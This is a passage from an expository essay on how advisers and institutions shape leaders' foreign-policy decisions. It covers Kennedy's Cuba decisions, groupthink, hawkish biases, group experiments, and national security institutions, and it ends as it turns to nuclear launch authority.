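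Kennedy wanted Castro gone but did not want the United States to be seen removing him. On 11 March he rejected the Trinidad plan as too conspicuous. Four days later the CIA produced another plan, for the Bay of Pigs, a thinly populated swamp about 100 miles west of Trinidad. The Chiefs called it "feasible", although they still preferred Trinidad and thought the swamp would keep local supporters away. The CIA's internal history later blamed the insistence on deniability for the failure, though the agency had its own reputation to protect.

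The change of site also removed a fallback that Kennedy had liked in February, in which a beaten force could slip into the Escambray mountains and fight on as guerrillas. On 29 March he asked whether the invaders could still do this. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, replied that they would all have to withdraw. General Maxwell Taylor, who led the inquiry afterwards, found that belief in the guerrilla option had greatly influenced Kennedy and his senior officials when they approved the landing. If both records are right, Kennedy had the correct answer 19 days before the invasion, but nobody reopened the decision.

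Several people had doubts about the plan, but few raised them in front of the planners, who would have had to respond. Senator William Fulbright did so at a meeting on 4 April. According to the State Department's digest, everyone else supported the plan, but notes that a general wrote up in May, after the failure, record Secretary of State Dean Rusk as opposing it. The next day, Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, set out his objections in a memorandum to President Kennedy (1961). He began by apologising for not giving "a properly ordered answer" when Kennedy had asked his opinion. He argued that the world would blame the United States however Cuban the force looked. He also argued that one landing would probably not topple Castro, and that a long fight would then create pressure to send in the marines.

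In a memorandum reprinted by Teaching American History in Maryland, Rusk's deputy, Chester Bowles, wrote that the government should not go ahead with the operation "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop". Rusk did not pass the memorandum on to Kennedy. The CIA's planners kept the operation from the agency's intelligence analysts, so the people promoting the plan were also the main judges of its chances.

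Bissell had said he could not hold the exile force together beyond early April, and Kennedy feared being accused of throwing away the last good chance to remove Castro. On 16 April, Kennedy took Rusk's advice and put off a second air strike on Castro's remaining aircraft. Bissell and another CIA official protested. Rusk offered to let them speak to the president, but they saw no point in doing so. The exiles landed the next morning, Castro's planes sank two of their supply ships, and by 19 April they had run out of ammunition.

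### Janis's explanation

The psychologist Irving Janis wanted to know how such able men had approved such a poor plan. In *Groupthink*, he argued that when people value belonging to a close-knit group, their wish to agree can override their effort to judge the alternatives realistically. He called this groupthink and rejected stupidity as the explanation.

Cohesion was the main condition for groupthink in Janis's theory. He thought groupthink was more likely if a cohesive group was also cut off from outsiders, had a leader who pushed his own preference, and lacked a methodical way of working. In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the research, Esser (1998) writes that Janis later added three conditions: similar views among members, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem, which a recent failure might cause.

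Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members of the group feel invulnerable and take their own morality for granted. They explain away warnings and stereotype the enemy. They keep doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Some become "mindguards", who protect the leader from unwelcome opinions. Janis's example was Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, who told Schlesinger to stop objecting because the president had made up his mind. These symptoms lead the group to consider too few aims and alternatives, neglect the risks of its choice and never reconsider options it has rejected. The group also gathers little information, reads it selectively and makes no plan for failure.

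The lack of a fall-back plan and Schlesinger's silence fit this account well. The supposed unanimity fits less well, because several advisers did object. In a reanalysis that Esser summarises, Clark McCauley concluded that at the Bay of Pigs people agreed in public without being privately convinced. This diagnosis is more hopeful, because a president whose advisers are already sceptical only has to get them to speak.

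### What Kennedy changed

Kennedy ordered Taylor's inquiry within days and received its report in June 1961. That month he told the Joint Chiefs to give him their advice directly and to consider more than the military side of a question. He also moved responsibility for large paramilitary operations from the CIA to the Defense Department. He brought Taylor into the White House as his military representative, and a new Situation Room there began to receive diplomatic and intelligence cables directly. Bissell and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, left within a year. Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, who were not foreign-policy specialists, started attending the important meetings to question the specialists.

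Janis also identified some working habits from October 1962. Advisers discussed the whole problem instead of defending their departments, outsiders joined the discussion, small groups worked separately, and President Kennedy stayed away from some sessions. The president never made these habits rules. Much of the public's early knowledge of them came from participants, above all from Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days* (1969). The habits were also not a check on the president, because they gave no adviser the power to block or delay his decisions.

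People often cite this story to recommend two more formal procedures. In devil's advocacy, a leader assigns someone to argue against the favoured option, whatever that person believes. This is easy to arrange, but colleagues know the person is playing a part and can discount the arguments. In multiple advocacy, which the political scientist Alexander George proposed in 1972, the president uses real disagreements among his advisers. A neutral official makes sure each side has comparable information, staff and access, and the president hears them argue before he decides. This takes time, and it fails if one side controls the information, as Bissell largely did in 1961.

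### From air strike to blockade

On the morning of 16 October 1962, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told him that a spy plane had photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings that followed. The extract in the JFK Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* shows that he had nearly decided on an air strike by the end of the first meeting. "We're certainly going to do number one," he said, meaning an attack on the missiles, and he left open only whether to add a wider strike or an invasion. Bundy had to ask whether he had ruled out diplomacy. McCauley therefore counts two decisions in the crisis. He attributes the quick agreement on a tough military response to groupthink, and only the later choice of a blockade to careful deliberation.

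The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, did the most to slow things down that evening. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, records him saying that nobody had thought through the consequences of a strike. He asked for the alternatives and their likely results to be written down overnight, including both views if the State and Defense departments disagreed. He also suggested stopping further weapons at sea while watching the missiles already in Cuba, though he didn't think this was a perfect solution.

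Other parts of the conversation were less careful. Robert Kennedy wondered whether they could find a pretext for war, "sink the *Maine* again or something". The president said the Soviet move was as if the United States had suddenly put missiles in Turkey, which would be dangerous, and Bundy reminded him that the United States had done so. The president had also drawn a different lesson from 1961 than the one Janis later credited him with. He said the missiles showed that "the Bay of Pigs was really right. If we had done it right."

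On 17 October Kennedy was campaigning in Connecticut. Accounts of the crisis often mention his absences from meetings, because people speak more freely when the boss is out of the room, and Robert Kennedy's memoir gives this as one reason for them. The reason given on the tape is secrecy. The trip was already in the president's diary, and Bundy wanted fewer meetings at the White House because "the cover will grow awfully thin". Kennedy's absence may still have helped the discussion, but it is not clear that he stayed away for that purpose.

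By the night of 18 October most of the advisers favoured a blockade. The Joint Chiefs did not, and Kennedy met them the next morning. Naftali and Zelikow (2001) published the recording of the meeting in *The Presidential Recordings*. Kennedy opened by telling the Chiefs that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union would probably seize West Berlin, "which leaves me only one alternative, which is to fire nuclear weapons". General Curtis LeMay of the air force disagreed about Berlin and called a blockade "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". Before leaving for Ohio and Illinois after the meeting, Kennedy asked his brother to "pull the group together", but he also asked Bundy, who had switched overnight to favouring an air strike, to keep that option open.

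The agreement on a blockade broke down at a State Department meeting that day. According to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), Bundy mentioned that he had spoken with the president and argued for a strike. Taylor, now chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and three others agreed with him. Robert Kennedy said "with a grin" that he too had just spoken with the president, and that a surprise attack would recall Pearl Harbor. The president was absent, but both sides were making it known that they had access to him.

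Rusk then proposed two working groups, one to develop the blockade and the other, under Bundy, to develop the air strike. In the late afternoon they criticised each other's plans. This came close to multiple advocacy, because people who believed in each option had several hours to work on it. But the meeting was lopsided, with about two hours spent on the blockade plan and little more than half an hour on the strike. Robert Kennedy had half-jokingly told his deputy, Nicholas Katzenbach, "Remember now, you're working for me." Katzenbach visited Bundy's group, possibly as a devil's advocate.

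Even so, the exchange improved the plan. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, said the navy should wait 24 hours after the announcement before enforcing the blockade, so that the Soviet government had time to send its captains new orders. Taylor had insisted that morning that choosing a blockade meant giving up the air strike. By evening McNamara and the military representatives accepted that a strike could follow if the blockade failed, so supporters of a strike could agree to a blockade without giving up that option.

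Kennedy cut his trip short and met the National Security Council on 20 October. *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (JFK: The Last Speech, 2026) records that McNamara, who favoured the blockade, also listed its disadvantages, including that it would be slow and cause political trouble at home. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on television two days later.

### The bargain over Turkey

Khrushchev wrote on 26 October offering to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In *ExComm Meeting of the NSC on the Missile Crisis*, Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, reported the American ambassador's view that the Turks would find this "absolutely anathema" as a matter of "prestige and politics". Kennedy's advisers wanted to avoid even the appearance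 of a trade, but the commentary in *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* notes that Kennedy thought a trade would look fair and reasonable.

Kennedy settled the matter outside the full group. That evening he met eight advisers in his office, without the vice-president, the head of the CIA or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He then sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone within four or five months if Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev announced his withdrawal the next day. The historian Sheldon Stern recounts for History News Network that when Eisenhower asked whether the Soviets had attached other conditions, Kennedy said there was only the promise not to invade Cuba.

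This complicates the usual account, because Kennedy made his main concession by bypassing the procedure credited with resolving the crisis. But the concession may not have been decisive. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that Khrushchev was already prepared to withdraw when the ambassador's report reached him.

### Fear, reputation and luck

Kennedy saw nuclear war as an immediate danger, and his fear of it made him cautious. LeMay, who expected no Soviet reprisal if the United States stood firm, had less reason to hesitate. But Kennedy already had this fear before he changed any procedures. During the Bay of Pigs landing, he refused to use American forces to rescue the exiles because he thought the Soviet Union might move on Berlin and start a world war, according to the Kennedy School of Government's *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*. Fear restrained Khrushchev too.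 In his letter of 26 October, he compared the two governments to men pulling on a rope with the knot of war tied in it.

Concern for reputation had helped to bring them to that point. McNamara thought the missiles did not change the strategic balance and called them "a domestic political problem". The Chiefs disagreed about the balance, but Kennedy too said that the Soviet Union could already destroy the United States. He was troubled instead by having publicly warned Khrushchev in September. "Last month I should have said that we don't care," he remarked on 16 October. He also disliked the idea that missiles would make the Cubans look "coequal with us". Stern writes in History News Network that Khrushchev expected Kennedy to accept the missiles as a fair answer to the American ones in Turkey and Italy, and badly underestimated how Americans would react. A secret bargain suited Kennedy because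 it protected his reputation, but it meant that Khrushchev had to retreat in public without being able to show what he had gained.

In *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, Roderick Kramer (1998) drew on newly released documents and memoirs to argue that political concerns explain the Bay of Pigs better than groupthink does. In his account, Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences and wanted to avoid a loss that would damage him. If Kramer is right, franker meetings in 1961 might have changed little. That seems too strong to me given the evidence on the fall-back plan, because a president worried about his reputation had good reason to want to know that the exiles could not escape.

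*Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992) found mixed support for Janis, though it is often cited against him. The study coded historians' accounts of ten decisions and compared each with ideal patterns of groupthink and vigilance. The Bay of Pigs matched groupthink and the missile crisis matched vigilance, as Janis had said. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 did not fit the groupthink pattern, so a disaster can follow a reasonable process. Groupthink had a lot to do with faults in structure and procedure and little to do with cohesion, the centre of Janis's theory. This weakens his psychological explanation but lends some support to procedural reform. However, the historians knew how each decision had turned out, which may have influenced how they described the meetings.

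McCauley's figures are another reason for caution. He checked each case for eight conditions that might produce groupthink, and found five at the Bay of Pigs and five in the decision to blockade Cuba.

Luck mattered as well. On 16 October the CIA had no evidence of nuclear warheads near the launchers, but warheads had already reached Cuba, including some for short-range weapons that Soviet troops could have fired at an American landing force. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and the crew of the submarine B-59 came close to using a nuclear torpedo. Officials in Washington could not have controlled these men by holding better meetings, although choosing a blockade over an invasion gave the men fewer occasions to act.

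### Two decisions by one president

Comparing Kennedy's decisions in 1961 and 1962 removes one selection effect, because the same man was president both times. But too much else changed between the two crises to isolate the effect of procedure. In 1961 he was new to office and had inherited a plan with a deadline. By 1962 he had been humiliated after following experts' advice and had replaced some of those experts. He also had photographs of the missiles, whereas in 1961 he had relied on promises of a Cuban uprising, and a mistake could now have killed millions. Any of these differences might have made him more careful even if he had run his meetings the same way.

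The record within the October crisis is better evidence because it shows particular people changing their judgments. Kennedy leaned towards a strike on the first day and chose a blockade on the fifth. In a television interview that December, he said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within 24 hours. The working groups used some of the extra time to add Thompson's delay and to establish that a strike could wait. So procedure can improve an option and keep a president from closing off others. But Kennedy was already afraid of escalation, so we can't tell from his case whether procedure could have restrained a president who shared LeMay's confidence.

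It also matters which questions a president puts through the procedure. After the Bay of Pigs, Robert Kennedy got angry at anyone who advised patience, and the administration then ran a secret sabotage campaign against Cuba. Khrushchev said he had sent the missiles to protect Castro from another American attack. On the evening of 16 October, in the same meeting where McNamara pleaded for consequences to be set out in writing, Bundy asked the president to approve more sabotage. The president declined to lay mines, but the raids inside Cuba went ahead after a few sentences of discussion, and nobody asked for their consequences in writing.

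## Do groups and advisory systems correct leaders' errors?

Kennedy's two decisions on Cuba can't show whether advice generally corrects leaders' errors. Researchers have looked for broader evidence in experiments that randomly assign people to decide alone or in a group, and in data on how governments in many countries organise advice. Much of this work responds to the idea that leaders tend to err towards war.

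### Biases that favour hawks

Kahneman and Renshon (2009) argue in *Hawkish Biases* that nearly all the biases psychologists have recently discovered are hawkish, meaning they favour confrontation. Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics, and Jonathan Renshon later ran the Island Game described earlier. They first made the argument in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 2007, after listing the biases found in "40 years of psychological research" (quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Do Biases Favor Hawks?*). They claim that when a leader hears from a hawk and a dove, the hawk's arguments will seem more persuasive than they should, though they don't claim that every decision is too aggressive.

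One of these biases is a tendency to take risks when every option looks like a loss. Given a choice between losing $890 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000, most people gamble, although the gamble costs $900 on average. A leader whose war is going badly faces a similar choice. Settling means accepting a certain loss, while fighting on will probably increase the loss but might avoid it.

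People also see intention in events that accident or circumstance would explain better. In a 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers thought of him. Participants tended to guess that the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew the writers had not chosen which side to argue. Kahneman and Renshon also cite interviews with political activists in five Middle Eastern countries, who attributed an adversary's hostile acts to his character and his friendly acts to circumstances. Someone who reasons this way gives the adversary no credit for friendly acts. Psychologists use the term intentionality bias for the related habit of assuming that harm was deliberate. If a fighter jet hits a patrol plane, for example, officials may suspect an order from the rival's capital before they consider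 a pilot's mistake.

The third bias is reactive devaluation, thinking less of an offer because a rival made it. In 2002 Ifat Maoz and colleagues reported that Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace proposal lower if they believed it came from the Palestinians. Some suspicion is reasonable, because a rival knows its own interests, so its willingness to make an offer is a clue to the offer's worth. People who can read the whole proposal should need that clue less, but their opinion still changes with who they think wrote it.

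Kahneman and Renshon offer their list of biases only as hypotheses for historians to check against what leaders believed at the time. The experiments behind the list did not involve conflict, and nobody can establish that a bias caused a particular war. Kahneman and Renshon also point out that European politicians in the 1930s would have done better to blame Hitler's conduct more on his character and less on the Treaty of Versailles.

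Kahneman and Renshon's list of biases is open to challenge. It includes loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains, because concessions feel like losses. But war also risks what a country already has, so loss aversion should make a contented government more cautious. They concede a similar point about optimism, which can make leaders too hopeful about negotiations as well as battles. Their case is therefore stronger for disputes that have already turned hostile than for whether a dispute will start.

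More thought does not necessarily help. In one experiment, Roderick Kramer asked some players of a computer game to imagine the other players' motives for several minutes, and this made them more suspicious of their partners. In related research, people who dwelt on a question became more confident in their mistaken answers. Extra days of deliberation helped Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis, but they spent much of that time comparing plans. A group that spends a week discussing a rival's secret intentions might become more hawkish.

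### Experiments with groups

Some scholars of international relations doubted that biases like these could explain what states do, because presidents and prime ministers usually decide after discussion with others, and one person's error might cancel another's. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this with three large experiments on the three biases just described.

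Kertzer and colleagues tested whether groups show smaller biases than individuals. Their participants were members of the public, not officials. Some decided alone, some in horizontal groups, where members decided as equals, and some in hierarchical groups, where one member had the final say, which is closer to a president with advisers. They measured each bias as the gap between people's answers to two versions of the same problem. For reactive devaluation, for example, the gap is between how people rate a proposal from a friend and how they rate the same proposal from a rival.

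In the experiments, groups were as susceptible to the bias as individuals, and neither way of organising them significantly reduced it. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. These results don't rule out a small benefit from either way of organising groups, but experiments this large would probably have detected a big one.

Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges "the idea of groups as a panacea". Joshua Kertzer applied the findings to the war in Ukraine, which was going worse than Vladimir Putin had expected. He thought discussion with advisers was unlikely to make Putin less willing to take further risks. That is plausible, but it goes well beyond the experiments, because Putin's advisers have more expertise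 than the participants and much more reason to fear disagreeing.

If individuals' biases persist undiminished in groups, experiments on individuals are more relevant to governments than the sceptics supposed. Kertzer and colleagues draw this conclusion only for the types of bias they studied. It may not hold for anger or wounded pride, which can affect one person in a meeting but not the others.

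### When a majority is worse than its members

The mathematics of voting helps to explain the result. Suppose that five advisers must judge whether a rival's troop movements are an exercise or preparation for an attack. Each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are right, so its chance of being right is

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84

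In the formula for the chance that a majority of five advisers is right, 10 is the number of ways to pick three advisers out of five, and 5 is the number of ways to pick four. Voting makes five fairly good judges as reliable as one very good judge. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general rule in 1785.

Now suppose that all five advisers tend to see hostile intent, and that the troops really are on an exercise. If this shared bias cuts each adviser's chance of being right to 40 per cent, the same formula gives about 32 per cent for the majority. The group is now less likely to be right than any one of its members, and adding people lowers its chances further. With 15 advisers, the majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time without the shared bias and 21 per cent with it.

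Shared bias differs from groupthink, in which people suppress their doubts to stay in agreement. If one of five advisers is right 70 per cent of the time and the other four copy him, the majority is also right 70 per cent of the time, so the other four add nothing. A leader can address that problem by collecting opinions separately. This would not remove a shared bias, because advisers who had never met would still lean the same way.

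The same thing happens when advisers estimate a quantity, such as how many days a campaign will last. If their estimates are off by *b* on average and scatter around that average with standard deviation *s*, the expected squared error of the mean of *n* independent estimates is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*

If advisers' estimates are on average ten days too optimistic, with a standard deviation of 20 days, one adviser's estimate has an expected squared error of 500. Averaging five independent estimates reduces this to 180, but adding more advisers can't reduce it below 100 because averaging doesn't remove the ten-day bias they share.

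### Bargaining, bluffing and voting rules

Brad LeVeck, one of Kertzer's co-authors, had earlier made a case for larger groups. In *The Democratic Peace and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), he and Neil Narang suggested that democracies rarely fight each other partly because more people, with more varied views, take part in their decisions. A government in a dispute has to guess how much its rival will concede, and demanding too much may lead to war. Pooling many guesses should bring the demand closer to what the rival will accept.

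LeVeck's two findings are compatible because the 2017 argument is about the scatter in people's guesses (*s* in the formula), while the 2022 experiments were about their shared error (*b*). A real cabinet has both problems. Its members may disagree about a rival's army but all overrate their own.

*Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games* (Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that tested groups in a confrontation where each side can bluff. One country, the defender, has received a threat from a rival. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only it knows which. It can give in or fight. If it fights, the rival can fight too or back down. A side that gives in or backs down loses *a*, and the other gains *a*. If both fight, a strong defender wins and a weak one loses, with *s* at stake for the defender and *r* for the rival.

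A strong defender should always fight, but a weak one has to decide how often to bluff. In the standard theory, it bluffs just often enough that its rival gains nothing by changing its response, and the rival fights just often enough that the weak defender gains nothing by changing how often it bluffs. Solving for those two points, when *r* and *s* are both larger than *a*, gives

chance that a weak defender bluffs = (*r* − *a*)/(*r* + *a*)

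chance that the rival fights back = 2*a*/(*s* + *a*)

If a concession costs $1 and a lost fight costs either side $2, the weak defender should bluff a third of the time and the rival should fight back two-thirds of the time.

People recruited at Californian universities played the game either as individuals or in teams of five. They did not play as the theory predicts, and the decisions of weak defenders and their rivals were closer to coin tosses than to its predictions. But teams were more likely than individuals to choose the best response to their opponents' actual play. Team members voted independently, so this improvement probably came from individual mistakes cancelling out, with little contribution from persuasion. The result supports the more favourable view of groups, at least for errors that people do not share.

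The voting rule also made a significant difference. Some teams fought if at least three members voted to. Others fought unless all five voted not to, so one member could commit the whole team to fighting. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of voting to fight, a team using majority rule would fight 16 per cent of the time, and a team that needs unanimity to stand down would fight 83 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues did not test the opposite rule, under which all five must vote to fight, but on the same assumption that team would fight about once in 400 times. These figures are only illustrative, because real members would vote differently under different rules, and so would their opponents.

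With a check in place, one refusal is enough to prevent a dangerous step. A check can therefore reduce the risk of war without improving anyone's judgment, unless everyone who could refuse has the same bias.

### Hawkish advisers and American presidents

In White House meetings, the president can ignore everyone else, and some political scientists have concluded that advisers' views hardly matter. Presidents appoint people who agree with them and exclude those who turn out to disagree. Lyndon Johnson, for example, shut his vice-president, Hubert Humphrey, out of discussions on Vietnam in 1965 after Humphrey opposed escalation.

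In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) studied the records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and advisers from 1947 to 1988. They classified more than 2,500 decisions, which ranged from diplomatic cooperation to conflict. They also compiled biographies of all 1,134 participants and used machine learning to estimate from these how hawkish each person was.

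Advisers gave the kind of advice their backgrounds would suggest. The more hawks dominated a discussion, the more likely the president was to choose a conflictual policy, even after controlling for his own hawkishness. So a president's choice of advisers also shapes, to some extent, which way his later decisions lean.

A selection effect could still explain part of this association. A president who expects a confrontation may invite more generals to the meeting, in which case his intentions led to the hawks' presence rather than the other way around. Jost and colleagues tested several such possibilities and the association held, but they could not assign advisers to presidents at random. Presidents may also choose advisers for reasons that don't appear in anyone's biography. *Foreign Policy Appointments* models these choices mathematically and assumes that a leader picks an appointee partly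 by considering how voters will judge his performance in a crisis.

These records also can't show whether the hawks gave bad advice. A conflictual decision may be the right one, as Kahneman and Renshon's example of Hitler suggests. Researchers need some measure of error to find out whether advisory systems reduce it.

### National security institutions in 152 countries

The political scientist Tyler Jost, in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), measures leaders' errors by whether governments that started international crises got what they wanted. In more than half of the crises that states have initiated since the Second World War, they did not. Jost thinks much of this failure was avoidable because somebody in the government already had the information the leader lacked. He looks for the explanation in national security institutions, meaning the rules for passing information between a leader and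 the diplomatic, defence and intelligence services.

| Type of institution | Can officials reach the leader? | Can departments check each other's reports? | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Yes | Yes | China in 1962, India in 2001–02 |
| Siloed | Yes | No | Pakistan in 1999, China in 2001 |
| Fragmented | Rarely | Rarely | India in 1962, China in 1969 and 1979 |

Siloed institutions give the leader plenty of information, but much of it comes from one department that nobody else can correct. Before the Kargil war of 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had no good way to check what the army told him about sending forces into Indian-held territory in Kashmir. With fragmented institutions, information doesn't reach the leader, and officials eventually stop gathering it because he won't use it. Jost also allows for a rare fourth type, which he calls dictatorial.

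He classified the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely than states with siloed or fragmented ones to start crises in which they failed to achieve their main aims. In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of the book, Mastro (2025) considers its most important statistical finding to be that institutional design predicts crisis decisions better than whether a country is a democracy. Advisory systems range from poor to good in both democracies and dictatorships.

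Success is an imperfect measure of judgment because it also depends on luck. Jost acknowledges this in ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, an interview about the book. He says that a bet with a 5 per cent chance of success is still a bad bet if it succeeds, and that researchers should look at patterns over time. Luck should even out across many crises, but the comparison works only if governments with different institutions take on crises of similar difficulty, and they may not. Mastro notes that allies of the United States are more likely to have integrated institutions. A powerful ally can also help a country get its way, so some of the success credited to those institutions may be due to the alliance.

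### China's war with Vietnam

Jost's account of the Sino-Vietnamese War shows how the mechanism is supposed to work. In February 1979 Deng Xiaoping sent the Chinese army into Vietnam for a short campaign to punish the country for invading Cambodia and moving closer to the Soviet Union. Deng had in mind China's border war with India in 1962, when a quick victory had persuaded the Indian government to change its policy.

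The comparison with India was poor. India had underestimated China's army in 1962, whereas Vietnam had spent most of the previous three decades fighting France and the United States, and had signed a treaty with the Soviet Union three months before the invasion. China eventually took its military objectives and withdrew in March, but Vietnam kept its troops in Cambodia for another ten years, and its officials concluded that they had taught China the lesson. According to Mastro, Jost attributes China's overconfidence to the fact that different parts of the bureaucracy had no regular way to scrutinise such assumptions.

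Whether the war was a miscalculation depends on what Deng wanted from it. Some historians think he also meant to show that the Soviet Union would not fight for Vietnam, and it did not. In the ChinaTalk interview, Jost relies on the aim Deng gave consistently in public and in private. This is reasonable, and better than guessing at hidden motives that happen to match the outcome, but his verdict depends on Deng having told his colleagues everything he hoped to gain.

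Mao Zedong's record allows a closer comparison, because he was China's personalist ruler throughout. In the spring of 1962 Chinese intelligence found signs that Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader in Taiwan, was preparing to invade the mainland. Mao took the threat seriously and consulted diplomats as well as military officers. The diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without American support. They asked American officials through a channel in Warsaw and received a reassuring answer, which Kennedy had personally approved. China mobilised its forces openly and did not attack.

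By March 1969 the Cultural Revolution had wrecked the links between Mao and his foreign-policy officials. Mao feared Soviet military action and decided to strike first to make the Soviet Union back off, so Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on the border. The Soviet government escalated instead, and by the autumn it was making veiled nuclear threats. Jost says that Soviet records from before the ambush give no indication that the Soviet Union was planning to attack, which would mean that the ambush caused the confrontation Mao was trying to prevent.

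As with Kennedy, other things had changed too. By 1969 Mao was older, more suspicious of the people around him, and facing a stronger opponent than Chiang. His diplomats doubted that the Soviet threat was so severe, which suggests that better links with them would at least have given him a reason to hesitate, though nobody knows whether he would have listened.

### Why leaders choose worse advice

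Many leaders do without integrated institutions, even if such institutions work better. *Bureaucracies at War* explains this as a trade-off between good information and political security. Well-informed officials who talk to each other are useful to a leader, but they can also embarrass him, organise opposition to his plans, and in some countries overthrow him.

A leader who trusts his officials therefore tends to choose integrated institutions. If he fears them but needs them because he faces serious threats abroad, he is likely to choose siloed institutions, which provide information but keep departments apart. If his future depends mainly on domestic policy, he needs them less and may shut them out, as in the extreme case of the Cultural Revolution. Johnson had milder reasons to be wary. He wanted Congress to pass a large programme of domestic reforms and worried about dissent among his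 officials, so he moved decisions on Vietnam out of the National Security Council and into small Tuesday lunches. Before the bombing campaign of 1965, government war games had repeatedly suggested that escalation would not stop North Vietnam from supporting the insurgency in the South.

Jost doubts that many leaders who frighten their officials recognize that the officials' reports are unreliable and discount them. He told ChinaTalk that officials in a fragmented system spend their effort working out what the boss believes, then either confirm it or write something too bland to get them into trouble. The boss enjoys the agreement and does not discount it enough. The institution makes this ordinary human bias more dangerous by giving the leader flattering evidence.

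The trade-off also makes it harder to prove that institutions cause better decisions. The leaders who reject integrated institutions are the ones who feel threatened, and that could lead to bad crises by itself. A president who fears a coup might start a border conflict to keep his army busy, and he would fail to achieve his stated aims because he never cared much about them. In that case, his fear of a coup would explain both the poor advisory system and the failure.

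In Jost's data, nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another, most of them years after taking office. A leader's fixed personality can't explain a change in the middle of his tenure. But a shift in the leader's political position usually prompted the change, and that shift could also have affected how he behaved towards other countries. The data therefore make temperament a less likely explanation for the results, but they don't rule out circumstances. A better test would be a reform that an outside event forced on an unwilling leader, but such cases are rare.

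Mastro raises a different objection, that information usually needs interpretation. Officials also face uncertainty, and departments can interpret the same evidence differently. A well-informed leader can still dismiss evidence that conflicts with his beliefs. Mastro cites research by Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found that leaders judge an adversary's intentions largely from personal impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrate on indicators they are trained to measure, such as military capabilities.

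This objection fits the experimental results. Integrated institutions should be good at supplying a missing fact, such as whether the United States supports Chiang, but less good at correcting a bias that everyone in them shares. They might help correct bias if departments lean in different directions, for example because diplomats learn to look for compromise while military officers learn to plan for force. Kertzer and colleagues' diverse groups did not get this benefit, presumably because their members differed in other ways but shared the same three biases. A leader who wants advisers' errors to cancel needs advisers who err in opposite directions, and finding them requires some knowledge of their past judgments.

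A poorly organised government can also mislead its rivals. In *Lost in Transmission*, Casler and Jost (2025) compare India's dealings with China in 1962 and with Pakistan in 1965, before and after India reformed how its bureaucracy shared information. They argue that a state sends garbled messages abroad when its departments do not coordinate. A rival with an intentionality bias could easily mistake the resulting contradictions for deceit.

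Laws can require a leader to have advisers, but they are less effective at making him use them. The US Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 and gave the secretaries of state and defense seats on it. That law was in force throughout Lyndon Johnson's presidency, but both secretaries also met with him at his Tuesday lunches, usually without the staff and papers that a formal meeting would have had.

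## Who can order a nuclear launch

The American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, meaning he needs no one's consent. The law gives him a National Security Council, but he can ignore it, and he is not required to consult anyone before giving the order. The Defense Department said so in a 2013 report on nuclear strategy, and the Biden administration used similar words in 2024, according to Executive Functions' *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

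Almost every step below the president involves more than one person. Whitlark's *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* (2019) describes the usual sequence. The president discusses plans and targets with the defense secretary, the head of Strategic Command and the commanders for the region, and then decides alone. He identifies himself with codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit". The Defense Department verifies the order and sends it to the launch crews.

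The crews work under the two-person rule. In a missile launch centre, two officers compare the message with codes from a safe and turn separate switches at the same time. A second launch centre normally has to send a matching command. Many weapons also have permissive action links, locks that prevent both crews and thieves from setting off the weapon without a code from higher command.

These checks confirm that the order came from the president, but they give nobody a say in whether he should have given it. Executive Functions quotes the book *After Trump*, by the lawyers Bob Bauer and Jack Goldsmith, which says the system "is not designed to check unreasonable, irrational, or impulsive presidential commands". Officers are supposed to refuse a clearly illegal order. But military lawyers review the war plans in advance, so crews have little reason to think an order is illegal if the president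 picks a prepared option.

### How sole authority arose

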